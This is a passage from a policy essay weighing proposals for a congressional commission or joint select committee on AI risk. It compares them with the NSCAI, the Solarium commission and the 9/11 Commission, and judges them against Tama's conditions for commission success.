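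They could also put the text in the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year. A proposal included in the act doesn't need a separate vote or its own time on the calendar. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through this bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The bill suits proposals about the Pentagon's use of AI very well, but duties for private developers are harder to include because the commerce committees will want a say and opponents can object that such duties have little to do with defence.

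Finally, the staff stayed on to lobby for their commissions' recommendations. The NSCAI pressed Congress to keep its provisions in the final text of one defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations In Final Version*. After its final report in March 2021, its executive director told Defense Daily that it had about six months to promote the recommendations, and that the next defence bill was a priority. The Solarium commission's executive director, Mark Montgomery, had been policy director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, so he knew how Congress puts defence bills together. His commission also wrote a guide to its recommendations for the incoming Biden administration.

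Lucky timing also helped the commission. The pandemic disrupted other groups' lobbying in 2020, and Montgomery recalled that his commission's proposals became some of the easiest to find for people filling the defence bill. Cybersecurity also had few established camps when the commission started. AI policy probably had fewer established camps in 2018 than it does now. A new AI panel could draft clauses and lobby for them as the commission did, but its members would arrive with firm positions on pre-emption and licensing, and companies and campaigners would be watching what they conceded.

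### Two proposals for the next Congress

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, asked Congress in October to set up a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Zoë Baird used to lead the Markle Foundation, and later advised the commerce secretary on technology. Her commission would include leaders of congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, other companies, public-interest groups and independent experts. It would answer four questions:

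1. What should the federal government do about AI, and which capabilities does it have or need to build?
2. What are the responsibilities of companies that develop or deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
3. How should developers, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

In late 2026 the Center for American Progress, where Baird is a senior fellow, proposed a different body in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The joint select committee, a temporary committee of members from both chambers, would address the danger of automated AI research, which the think tank considers urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

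| Condition | Baird's commission | Joint select committee |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Developers' warnings and the July breakout, but no disaster like 9/11 | The same |
| Created by the executive branch | No | No |
| Narrow mandate | No, four broad questions | Yes, automated AI research |
| Members from outside Congress | Yes | No |

Neither proposal meets all of Tama's conditions. Baird treats the developers' unusual warnings about their own products as a reason to act. But a warning is not a disaster or a scandal, and Congress has so far responded with more hearings and bills than laws. If the July breakout doesn't count as a crisis, Tama's 31% average for non-crisis commissions is the better starting point for a forecast.

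The joint committee has the advantage of a single subject, but its weakness is that its members are politicians. Congress investigated the 2001 attacks in a similar way, through a joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees. The inquiry uncovered important failures, but its members split along party lines over who was to blame and failed to agree on remedies, and the 9/11 Commission soon overshadowed it. An AI committee might have less to quarrel about if it looked mainly at future rules instead of assigning blame.

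The precedents Baird cites give her mixed support. The Aspin–Brown Commission, which she cites for its work after the Cold War, scored below the median in Tama's ratings. The 9/11 Commission scored highest but was slow. Congress created it in November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks, and it reported in July 2004. Her best example of speed is a task force run by the Markle Foundation, which she led at the time. The task force produced an intelligence-sharing plan within six months, and she writes that agencies started to follow it before the 9/11 Commission reported. But a private foundation can choose a task force's members itself, so this one didn't have to wait for party leaders to appoint anyone.

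The NSCAI is a closer comparison. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018) notes that the law gave the commission six months to report. The commission issued several sets of recommendations before its final report, but that report came 31 months after the law. Montgomery told FDD that many commissions spend 12 to 18 months on hiring, offices and other preparations that should take two. Baird wants the new Congress to be ready to legislate by spring 2027. Even if it created her commission in the first week of January, a first report six months later would arrive in July.

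An old objection to commissions is that politicians use them to put off decisions. Lloyd Cutler, who advised Presidents Carter and Clinton, used to joke about a president who leaves his successor instructions to blame him for the first crisis and appoint a commission in the second. Obama called forming a commission "the oldest Washington stunt in the book". The objection is stronger than usual for AI because new models appear so quickly.

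Tama accepts that politicians often create commissions to avoid blame, but argues that the motive doesn't determine the result. Bush's commission on Iraq's weapons supports him. A commission delays a law only if Congress would otherwise have passed one, which it probably would not have done in 2026. In 2027, with Democratic majorities preparing bills on testing and liability, a commission could give wavering members a respectable reason to wait.

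Baird's answer is to take some steps immediately, including requiring government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies. But legislators already disagree about these requirements. Congress would have less need for the commission if it could pass them quickly. Otherwise, it might create the commission and leave the requirements until later. Congress could reduce the risk of delay by keeping existing bills moving through committee while the commission works, and by asking the commission for draft clauses as well as a report. A report in July would still be late for that year's defence bill. The Solarium commission, by comparison, had published its proposals in March.
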